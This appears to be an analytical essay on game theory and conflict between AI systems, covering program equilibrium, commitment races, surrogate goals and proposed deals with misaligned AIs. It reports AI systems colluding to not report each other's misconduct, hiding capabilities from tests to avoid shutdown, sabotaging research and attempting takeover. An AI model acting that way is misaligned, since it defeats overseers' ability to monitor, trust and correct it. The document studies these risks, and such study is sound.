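In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain by trying.

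In Powell's terms, this proposal tries to prevent the shift in power instead of making the leader's promises believable. The threat is credible because a state that is falling behind would gain by carrying it out, which is also why preventive war is tempting. But states would have to notice a dangerous project in time. A breakthrough in automated research might look like ordinary computing from outside, and so be harder to detect than a nuclear test. Without a clear line between permitted and forbidden projects, a state could also provoke an attack by accident or tell itself that it had not yet crossed the line.

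Sabotage may also only delay a project. The leader could rebuild in a hidden or better-defended place, and its rivals would have to keep watching and attacking. Eisenhower worried about a similar situation, in which the burden of deterrence makes a decisive war more attractive. A victim of sabotage might also retaliate against targets other than data centres. The proposal could allow time for an agreement, but it can't replace one.

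Leaders' personal interests can make agreement harder. Powell shows that if winning a war would make a government more likely to stay in power, it may choose war over a settlement that would be better for the country. Its domestic opponents might prefer to compensate it for keeping the peace, but they cannot be trusted to do so once they take office.

### When one side can hardly lose

Most of these arguments assume that both sides could do serious damage. For this reason, Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human power. He compares far stronger systems to people who step on anthills, because a side loses less by fighting as its advantage grows. He thinks models of strategic conflict do not apply to such cases.

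Some optimists reply that economic models of war and trade still work well when the parties differ greatly in power or have entirely different goals. These models usually treat people as indifferent to strangers, but they do not predict constant war between strangers. The optimists also point out that many people would expect genetically enhanced humans, even much more intelligent ones, to trade and compromise with everyone else.

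In the bargaining model, a peaceful settlement exists even when power is extremely unequal, but it leaves the weaker side very little. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.999 and would lose only 0.0005 of the prize by fighting. A will accept any deal that gives it at least 0.9985 of the prize, which leaves B with at most 0.0015. If B needs a hundredth of the prize to survive, no settlement that A would accept can keep B alive, so B has nothing to lose by resisting, even with almost no chance of winning.

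Trade improves B's prospects only if A respects B's property. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 100 units of maintenance, while a person can do one unit of research or five of maintenance. They can still trade, because the person's five units of maintenance free enough of the AI's time for five units of research, and the person would accept anything above one unit in return. The AI gains up to four units an hour by trading. But if it could use the person's land and energy to do 50 more units of research an hour, it would gain more by taking them, unless doing so took a lot of resources or was dangerous.

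The optimists are right that a large gap in ability does not eliminate the gains from trade. But those gains protect the weaker side only while the stronger side would gain more from trading than from seizing the weaker side's possessions, after accounting for the losses it would suffer in seizing them. Other powerful agents could increase those losses. If AI systems rely on property law among themselves, they might punish one that robbed humans, since it might rob them next. But they could also agree that the law no longer covers humans, who might be too weak to stop them.

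The Nanjing experiment gives some evidence that higher fighting costs deter attacks. Abbink and colleagues changed the cost from five tokens to either one or nine. Declining players attacked in 71.8 per cent of rounds when it was one token and 26.8 per cent when it was nine. At the higher cost, they attacked in only 7.8 per cent of rounds when the rising player offered all ten first-stage tokens. The attackers were students with an 80 per cent chance of winning, which is far from overwhelming superiority. Still, the result is consistent with Ou's simulation, in which strong civilisations mostly stopped destroying weak ones once doing so carried a larger penalty.

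Once extreme inequality stops growing, neither side has a motive for preventive war, because the stronger side has nothing to fear and the weaker side cannot win. The danger is greatest earlier, while the side that expects to become powerless can still fight to prevent it. The smaller the share it expects to end up with, the more reason it has to fight early.

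## Making promises that bind: inspection, conditional commitments and shared successors

In Powell's model, a declining power attacks because nothing can hold its rival to a promise. People solve many such problems through courts, but courts are little use in disputes between parties they cannot overrule. Artificial agents might have another option, because engineers can copy, read and test software. One agent could show another how it makes decisions, and could rewrite itself so that it cannot break its word. This is the main reason to think that capable machines could be more peaceful than people.

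### A program that reads its opponent

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how conditional commitments could work in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a computer program that chooses for it, and each program can read the other's text first. One such program holds back if the other program's text is identical to its own and attacks otherwise.

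Suppose A and B both submit this program in the prisoner's dilemma described near the start. The texts match, so both hold back and each gets 4. If A submits any other program, B's program attacks, and A gets 2 by attacking or 0 by holding back. Both are less than 4, so A has no reason to switch, and neither does B. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium, even though attacking is always better in the original game.

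Neither player has to trust the other's intentions. In the original game, B's action stays the same whatever A does, so A gains by attacking. Here, B's program responds to A's program, so A can't prepare a betrayal without provoking an attack.

Peace is still not guaranteed, because two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium. The rule is also fragile, because an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make two programs that both follow it attack each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to incompatible cliques at war.

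*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which the programs could hardly be identical. Two charitable funds each have $10,000. Both value a dollar spent on climate work at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units, and if both fund climate work, each gets 40,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other funds climate work gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. If AI systems manage the funds, each may need code specific to its own town, in which case programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would never cooperate.

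### Programs that need not match

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which holds back if it can prove that its opponent will hold back against it, and otherwise attacks. Two FairBots always hold back against each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

Let X be the statement that both programs hold back. If a proof of X exists, each FairBot will find it and hold back, so X will be true. The programs can prove this conditional from how FairBot works. Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. A proof of X therefore exists, and both programs find it and hold back.

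FairBot never cooperates with an attacker, provided its proof system proves only true statements. It can also cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages. A variant called PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but attacks programs that always cooperate. The ability to read an opponent therefore protects conditional cooperators better than unconditional ones.

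Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two FairBots with a limit on the length of proofs still cooperate, rather than running out of room and attacking, if the limit is high enough.

What a program tries to prove matters as much as how well it reasons. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) compare a limited version of FairBot with its mirror image, which holds back unless it can prove that its opponent will attack. Two copies of the mirror image attack each other, even though each holds back by default. If a proof that both will attack exists, each will find it and attack, and by Löb's theorem this implies that the proof does exist. When the mirror image meets the limited FairBot, it holds back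 and FairBot attacks. Duclaux and colleagues checked these results in Lean. Searching for proof of hostility can therefore create hostility, much as fear does in the dark forest, even though programs with equally powerful searches stay peaceful when they look for proof of peace.

A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple program that avoids this problem. In the version Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, the program has a 1 per cent chance of holding back without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the simulation and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about a hundred levels on average. The last program in the chain holds back, and every program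 above it copies that choice.

An opponent that always attacks gets 5 one time in a hundred and 2 the rest of the time. It averages 2.03, well below the 4 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that simulation-based and proof-based programs of this kind also cooperate with each other, so agents would not all have to use the same method.

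### Promises that depend on other promises

These programs are conditional commitments, which can contradict each other. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both adverts. Kalai and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making each promise depend on the text of the other promise, not on the resulting action. For example, a shop could promise to charge $50 less than the figure printed in its rival's advert. If both shops did this, both would charge $450.

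With enough such promises, two players can reach any possible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone. Clifton's essay relies on this theorem. In one example, both players get 2 if they both fight. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. A fair lottery to decide who gives way gives each player 5 on average, but the loser would rather fight for 2 than accept nothing. The lottery works if each player has bound itself to obey the result on condition that the other has too. This solves the problem of the indivisible holy site in Clifton's essay.

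A conditional commitment would also have prevented the war over two prizes in the previous section. The rising side could have bound itself to leave the declining side 0.6 of tomorrow's prize if the declining side bound itself not to attack today.

Critch, Dennis and Russell argue in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that conditional commitments may be available more often than they seem. Players who face a game only once need some way to form matching expectations before they can reach an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If they are open enough with each other to do that, they can often also reveal enough about how they work to make conditional promises.

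The theorem does not determine which outcome the players will choose. In the fighting game, they could agree on average payoffs of 8 and 2, 2 and 8, or anything in between. They may also fail to agree, because each can bind itself to a demand that is incompatible with the other's.

### Revealing strength without revealing a weakness

Kalai and colleagues assume the players have no secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the approach to players who have them. In their example, one country proposes a division of territory to another without knowing whether the other's army is strong or weak. The second country also has a vulnerable site in one of two places. The first would gain by attacking the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so if the two places are equally likely, it attacks neither.

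A strong country could prevent a war by letting inspectors count its troops, but the inspectors would also find a vulnerable site. It therefore keeps them out, and if its rival thinks it is probably weak, the two go to war. A country is usually under pressure to disclose good news about its strength, but here the proof would also expose a weakness.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side reveals its secrets only if the other has bound itself to reveal its own and to carry out an agreed settlement, which can include a promise not to attack the site. A side that refuses these terms learns nothing and faces punishment. The inspection of copies that Clifton's essay suggests could serve the same purpose if the copies reported only what the agents need to reach a bargain.

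Verified disclosure can overcome the impossibility results described earlier. No procedure could guarantee peace in the example where the strong beat the weak 90 per cent of the time and war destroyed a fifth of the prize. But if both sides can prove their strength, a strong side can take 90 per cent of the prize against a weak one, and equally matched sides can take half each. Both sides do better under these divisions than in a war.

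### One successor for two sets of goals

Two AI systems could go further and replace themselves with a single system that serves both of their goals, an idea known as a values handshake. In an example by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in LessWrong's entry on the subject, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another into thumbtacks. If both agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they can rewrite themselves as one system that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

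Alexander sees two advantages over dividing the territory. The successor can use each resource for the product it suits best, and it can present a united front to any third party. Merging also leaves neither original system around to demand better terms later. If a declining side and a rising side merged today, the rising side's future strength would no longer threaten the bargain.

The two systems would have to word the successor's goals carefully. Suppose that a unit of matter makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack. A successor that maximises 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks will make only paperclips, because each unit of matter is worth 0.6 as a paperclip and 0.4 as a thumbtack. The systems would have to specify the mix itself, or a goal that gives less weight to each additional paperclip or thumbtack. They would also need to agree on the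 odds of a war, and to check that neither had kept a hidden copy of itself.

### An artificial treaty enforcer

Two parties that do not want to merge could jointly build an AI system just to enforce a treaty between them. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that AI could help with nuclear disarmament and help prevent war by improving monitoring. An enforcer would also punish violations. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than 1 for attacking makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, and a penalty of more than 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. If the enforcer detects only half of all attacks, these penalties have to double.

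People who have promised to punish a violation may later decide that punishing it isn't worthwhile. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) illustrates this with a misaligned AI that needs zinc and can either buy it from the people who own it or steal it. The owners will punish a theft only if punishing it harms them less than letting the AI keep the zinc. If so, the AI trades with them even though it cares nothing for people. Otherwise, it steals. An artificial enforcer could be more credible because its designers could build it to punish violations even when doing so brings no benefit.

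An enforcer strong enough to restrain a great power would be dangerous if its designers got its goals wrong. It would also have to be in place before either side became strong enough to ignore it. *Law-Following AI 3* describes another difficulty for two leading nations that agree not to race to build AGI and to share its economic benefits. If AI agents are willing to break the law for the people they serve, each nation has reason to expect the other to use them to evade the agreement later. A treaty would be more credible if AI agents refused to help violate it, even without a separate enforcer.

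### Experiments with visible source code

Language models can already play games of this kind. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models could understand strategies written as code. The models read 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled all the names.

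Copies of another model, Kimi-K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception when it helped. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, a copy could read its opponent's previous one, and the programs could read each other as they ran.

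After the first stage, all but 9.9 per cent of the models' strategies responded to the opponent's previous program. The other types exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate which types would spread if successful ones became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population was stable, but so was a deceptive one. In a second game, where players moved around a grid and could take coins at each other's expense, the agents that only maximised their score displaced both other types.

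These results don't isolate the effect of transparency, because players in a repeated game can reward and punish each other without reading any code. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' programs read the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as the models turned to simple reciprocal strategies.

Duclaux and colleagues tested transparency more directly in simulations where each pair of programs plays a prisoner's dilemma once. The eight hand-written programs included the limited FairBot and its mirror image. Every simulated population ended up cooperating completely when the programs could read each other fully. With only partial information, more transparency generally led to more cooperation, except in a few narrow ranges at low transparency.

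Duclaux and colleagues regard this partly as a warning. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to monitor or challenge each other, and systems that can verify each other's promises could agree not to report misconduct. An arrangement that prevents conflict between AI systems may therefore undermine human oversight.

### What inspection can miss

All these schemes assume that the program an agent shows is the one that will control its actions. Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency makes no difference if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. The only stable outcomes are then those of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual attack. A state could, for example, show inspectors a peaceful AI system and connect a different one to its weapons. Building a successor together would help, because each side could watch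 the construction, but both sides would still have to ensure that the successor controlled their weapons and resources.

Reading the right program may not be enough to predict what an agent will do. A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical weights, which are much harder to interpret than a short program with a clear rule. Inspectors could test a copy, but Duclaux and colleagues note that such tests are reliable only if the system can't distinguish a test from a real situation. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that agents may use incompatible methods of commitment.

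Agents may also have good reasons to avoid inspection. In Mohseni's model, people test an AI system and shut it down if they find it highly capable. Staying in use is worth *V* to the system, hiding its ability reduces its payoff by *ζ*, and the test exposes it with probability *η*. It hides if (1 − *η*)*V* is greater than *ζ*. If *V* is 10 and *ζ* is 1, it hides unless the test exposes it at least 90 per cent of the time. Aligned systems have as much reason to hide as misaligned ones, so the test doesn't help people tell them apart. Better tests would help, and so would offering honest systems a better outcome than shutdown.

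### Why the remedies may come too late

Clifton gives three reasons why capable agents might still fail to use these methods: competition, abilities that arrive in the wrong order, and the complexity of what has to be verified. Competition can discourage transparency. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of winning a conflict, and spending a year on a transparent design would reduce this to 30 per cent. If its rival refuses to reciprocate, the agent has weakened itself for nothing. If both would have to pause, neither may want to pause first.

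The order in which AI systems gain abilities matters because an early system might be able to attack infrastructure long before it can design a trustworthy successor. More intelligence might not make verification easier, because the agents being verified would also become more complex.

A numerical example illustrates Clifton's warning about slightly more believable threats. Suppose A can bind itself to attack B unless B makes a concession worth 0.3 to A. If B refuses, A has to attack and loses 0.2. B concedes if it can confirm that A has bound itself, and refuses otherwise. On average, A gains from making the threat only if B can confirm the commitment more than 40 per cent of the time.

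| How often B can confirm the threat | A's average gain from threatening | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.05 | 0%, because A makes no threat |
| 60% | 0.10 | 40% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0%, because B gives way |

Better verification first causes attacks and then, as it improves further, eliminates them. Even after the attacks stop, the threatened agent is worse off than when the other agent could not make a credible threat. The ability to make binding commitments allows extortion as well as treaties, so agents would benefit from developing ways to promise restraint before ways to make threats.

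### Deals between people and AI systems

People might use binding promises to make peace with misaligned AI systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to have much chance of taking over. Such a system could reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research or point out security flaws. In return, its developer would donate to a foundation that furthers the system's interests, holding back most of the money until people can check whether the system kept its side of the deal. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a similar deal in which the AI agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028.

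An early AI system may have good reason to accept a promised share of the future in return for not attempting a takeover, because more capable systems will soon replace it and may not share its goals. Suppose that it values each extra share of the future equally and has a 1 per cent chance of seizing all of it. If it thinks people are 50 per cent likely to keep their promise, an offer of just over 2 per cent is enough. If it thinks they are only 10 per cent likely to do so, they must offer more than 10 per cent. But a system with a 60 per cent chance of taking over would reject even a promise of the whole future if it thought people were only 50 per cent likely to keep it. These calculations ignore any penalty for a failed takeover, which would make a deal more attractive.

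Redwood Research identifies humans' lack of credibility as the main obstacle to making deals with AI systems. AI systems can't enforce contracts in court, so its proposal relies on a foundation's trustees to represent them. A developer also controls much of what a system sees and could invent a deal to trick it into confessing. The system may then forget the negotiation, while the developer keeps whatever the system revealed. Redwood Research suggests training the system on documents about the deal so that it remembers the terms. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is intended to help companies make offers that AI systems can believe.

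Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that researchers disagree about whether AI systems have coherent goals. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that systems may not need coherent goals for some simple deals. These deals only require that a system behaves better when people make it an offer, and that its behaviour depends on whether they keep their word.

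The taxonomy treats human promises as more credible than Redwood Research does, but gives more weight to other obstacles. A company may lack the authority to promise an AI system a share of the future, and people can't immediately check an AI's promise not to attempt a takeover. The taxonomy therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify quickly, such as payment for evidence of misalignment.

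Developers may also have little time to make such deals. While they can fully control a system, they have little reason to offer it anything in return for cooperation. If its successor is suddenly much more capable, the successor may already be so powerful that nothing they can credibly offer would be enough.

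## Commitments that collide: when the power to bind oneself causes the fight

Two agents that keep no secrets and can make unbreakable promises may still fight if they bind themselves to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

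Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explains why agents might rush into this position. Agents that choose only by expected consequences ignore how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them cowards, because they give in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, and bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in. Concern for reputation often restrains them, since giving in can invite more threats, as when a child hands over lunch money to a bully. When the stakes are high or reputation matters little, each agent does best by committing first and leaving the other to adapt.

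Here, an agent moves "first" if it commits before learning about the other's commitment, regardless of which agent commits earlier in time. Agents would benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing early, while it knows little.

### A demand game

Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide, and each can either demand 8 or take a moderate line.

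| | B is moderate | B demands 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A is moderate | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| A demands 8 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Let *q* be the chance that B demands 8. A can expect 8(1 − *q*) from demanding 8 and 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* from moderation, so demanding is better when *q* is below 0.6. If each agent thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to demand 8, both do so and get nothing.

The game is a version of Chicken, so it also has an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random. Each demands 60 per cent of the time, and they destroy the prize 36 per cent of the time. They average 3.2 each, instead of the 5 they would get if both were moderate.

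### How knowledge can weaken the agent that has it

Suppose A can see B's choice before making its own, and B knows this. B demands 8, and A does best by accepting 2. B gets the larger share without knowing anything about A's plans, because A has seen B's demand. They avoid destroying the prize, but A gets less than the 3.2 it would average in the random equilibrium, so it has a reason not to look at B's choice.

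DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that an agent could therefore avoid learning about its rival's commitments until it can make a more sophisticated commitment of its own. The aim is to show the rival that an early demand will not influence the agent. This is risky because the rival might do the same.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni considers how two agents, Alice and Bob, might try to guarantee compatible demands. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own, but Alice could write her program to demand more if he looks, because an agent that looks probably intends to adapt. Bob could instead commit, without looking, to a program that lowers its demand if the two demands clash, but Alice could write hers to demand more from any program of that kind.

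The remaining possibility is that similar agents will reason alike, so each can treat its own choice as determining the other's. But even agents that share a theory of rational choice may reason differently. DiGiovanni concludes that none of these methods guarantees a deal, but that a clash is not inevitable either.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents need not rush to commit. An agent mainly needs to finish thinking before it reads its rival's commitment, and it can put off reading for as long as it likes. The post's author later found two problems. An agent that thinks carefully about its rival may work out the rival's commitment by accident. The agent may also gain by making an exception for any rival that committed to a demand without foreseeing the exception. Yielding to such a rival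 avoids a fight and does not seem to encourage anyone to make demands. But the exception lets ignorant agents win by making rigid demands, so the race to commit may start again.

### Refusing to reward a demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety and decision theory researcher, replies that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. If a rival demands $6 out of $10 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he would accept with a probability just below five in six. The rival then averages slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more.

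In the demand game, an agent with this policy would accept a demand for 8 just under 62.5 per cent of the time. Against a rival that has already committed, the policy lowers the agent's average payoff from 2 to about 1.25, but a rival that foresees the policy has no reason to commit to the demand.

How well refusal deters demands depends on how many agents adopt it. Suppose that moderate agents always get 5, and that a demander cannot tell in advance who will refuse. If 80 per cent of agents sometimes refuse and the rest always yield, demanding is unprofitable only if the refusers accept less than about 53 per cent of the time. If fewer than three in eight agents ever refuse, demanding is profitable even when those agents refuse every time.

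Kokotajlo agrees that well-designed agents would probably handle such situations safely, but is not confident that the agents people build will be well designed. Under standard accounts of rationality, an agent should give the best response to what others do, and developers might build an AI that way. An AI might also learn this habit early because it works well in most settings, and already be caught in a race by the time it could redesign itself. Kokotajlo still expects AI systems to manage these problems better than people do. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the reply leaves an underlying problem unresolved, because the reply describes a good response in one game but gives no general method.

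Part of that problem is that agents may disagree about what is fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies but define a fair share differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, and A can use all of them but B can use only 5. The Nash solution gives each side 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.67 and B 3.33, which is two-thirds of each side's maximum. If each side adopts the standard that favours it, their claims add up to 11.67, and each sees the other as a bully. If both have committed to punish bullying with war, they fight. If B used Yudkowsky's rule instead, it would accept A's claim just under 75 per cent of the time, so they would fight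 about one time in four.

### Deciding before learning

Some decision theorists hope superintelligent agents will avoid these traps by being updateless, which means following whatever policy looked best before they learned the facts of their situation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you see heads, paying loses you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

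The same approach can defeat threats, because an agent can decide in advance never to give in and then stick to that policy when threatened. Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless decision theory, argues that this does not solve the problem in general, because the best policy depends on the agent's initial beliefs. In the demand game, an updateless agent that initially thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to demand 8 will demand 8 itself, and will not back down when it learns that the rival has done the same, so two such agents destroy the prize.

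Soto describes a trade-off between learning, which lets an agent adapt to the facts, and keeping its choices independent of what a rival does, which prevents the rival from manipulating it. An agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. It can be updateless about some facts and not others, but Soto sees no simple rule for choosing which. Greater intelligence may not solve this problem, since an agent that understands more game theory will also face rivals that are harder to understand.

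Critics reply that an agent could be designed so that information never harms it. For example, if it learned that its rival would not swerve, it could still drive straight often enough to make the rival regret its commitment. Soto answers that this, too, works only if the rival has suitable beliefs, because the rival may have committed to punishing such resistance. It is also unclear which kind of agent would prosper over time. Updateless agents in effect bet everything on their first guess, while agents that always adapt may lose most of their resources to bullies. Soto does think that some kinds of knowledge are probably safe to acquire, and that agents might recognise them before a race begins.

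### Softening the fight without changing the demands

If agents can't be sure of avoiding a clash, they could try to make it less destructive, but the obvious way of doing this can backfire because a milder clash makes demanding more attractive. Suppose that two demands for 8 left each agent with 1 instead of nothing. If the agents still demanded 60 per cent of the time, their average payoff would rise from 3.2 to 3.56. But in the new random equilibrium, each agent demands 75 per cent of the time, and the average payoff falls to 2.75.

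A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents do not have to agree on a fair division or predict how the original game would have gone. The usual approach is to reduce the damage from conflict while bargaining as if it were unchanged.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) does this by changing the payoffs without changing the incentives. In its version of Chicken, both players get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede, because swerving is always better.

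The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and to let what they write determine their actions. If only Player 1 writes "dare", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "swerve", Player 2 again concedes, and a payment of 4 gives them 4 each. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2.

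Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Daring is still the better choice when the other player is less than one-sixth likely to dare, so the players have no reason to change how they play. Neither does worse than before in any outcome.

The demand game has no unused option that could make such improvements possible. Three of its four outcomes already share out all 10 units, so neither agent can gain there unless the other loses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside party can help. Suppose A and B agree that, if both demand 8, they will give the whole prize to an outside buyer instead of destroying it. A buyer who expects this to happen 36 per cent of the time would pay up to 3.6 for the right to the prize. If A and B split 3.6 equally beforehand, each agent's payoff rises by 1.8 in every outcome and their incentives don't change. Their average payoffs rise from 3.2 to 5. But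 A and B must be able to bind themselves to hand over the prize, and the buyer must believe that they will.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal protects an agent's owner by giving threats a harmless target. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

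Alice must believe that Bob's agent cares equally about both threats. If she suspects that it would ignore a threat to burn money, she will use the advertisements as her threat instead. Even if she believes that it cares equally, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave in this way, using 101 scenarios that paired an ordinary threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money. Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked much less well than two other methods. One was to fine-tune a model (train it further) to respond the same way to both kinds of threat. The other used three separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The last prompt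 left out the fact that the real threat was harmless, so that fact could not make the model less likely than usual to give in.

Fine-tuning and the three-prompt method matched the two responses about equally well, but the three-prompt method had fewer side effects in other situations. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones, and did not test whether a rival would believe that the responses matched.

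### Simulated wars and the conditions for agreement

Agents could also bargain as before but agree that, if they fail to reach a deal, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as a form of renegotiation. In another of its examples, A demands a 50 per cent say in a future AI's values, while B demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, A and B make the same demands, but if these clash, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, so that the fight still happens but does less damage.

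An agent may hesitate to join such a scheme for three reasons. Its rival might join too and then demand more because fighting has become less dangerous. A rival that stays out might also demand more. Or the two might insist on different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem.

An agent can deal with the first risk by taking part only if its rival makes the same demand it would have made if the agent had stayed out. The Center on Long-Term Risk is unsure whether this condition is strict enough. A rival might demand 60 per cent whether or not the agent takes part, but only because, when it set the demand, it expected the agent to take part. If it had known the agent would stay out, it might have demanded 50 per cent.

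*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which agents would choose to overcome all three risks. The paper's method leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded completely to the other's demand. In the demand game, each agent would get at least 2 even if both demanded 8.

The result requires agents to commit independently and to verify what each other's programs would have done in other circumstances, which is much harder than observing what they do. It also requires an agent to believe that rivals who do not take part will not bargain harder against it. The argument for this belief is that a rival who bargained harder would not qualify for the milder outcome. But a rival may follow a cruder rule, such as demanding more from any agent that uses these methods.

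Surrogate goals may avoid some of the problems with verification, because a rival would only have to check that the agent has the new goal and full control of the bargaining. But they probably have to be adopted before other bargaining commitments. An owner who knows that threats have become harmless can risk setting more aggressive demands, and rivals who expect this may refuse to cooperate.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but that early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for that situation would allow it to.

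### Commitments that can be withdrawn

Another proposal would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Agents would publish their commitments on a shared system that timestamps them. Before the period ends, each agent would decide whether to withdraw and submit its decision encrypted, so that no agent could pressure another by announcing its decision early. The agent that published later could make its decision depend on the earlier agent's.

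Suppose A publishes a demand for 8, and B publishes the same demand a second later, before seeing A's. B can submit the decision "withdraw unless A withdraws". If A doesn't withdraw, B does, so A gets 8 and B gets 2, and the prize isn't destroyed. A variant of the rules lets the earlier agent's decision depend on the later one's, so the two can replace a hasty result with one they both prefer.

This proposal still rewards speed, and B can stand firm, hoping that A will back down. It also assumes that commitments made on the shared system are more credible than any made elsewhere. An agent that could bind itself privately would have no use for the waiting period. An agent might also defeat the secrecy by having a trusted third party submit its decision and vouch for it in advance.

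### Layered fallbacks

Agents could also prepare several responses and use the harsher ones only if the others fail. They would first look for a joint plan that both consider fair, such as an equal split or a coin toss. If a rival refused, an agent would keep the rival's average payoff slightly below what the fair plan offered. For example, the agent could yield to a demand for 8 only 60 per cent of the time, leaving the rival with an average of 4.8. This deters only rivals that can verify the policy before they commit.

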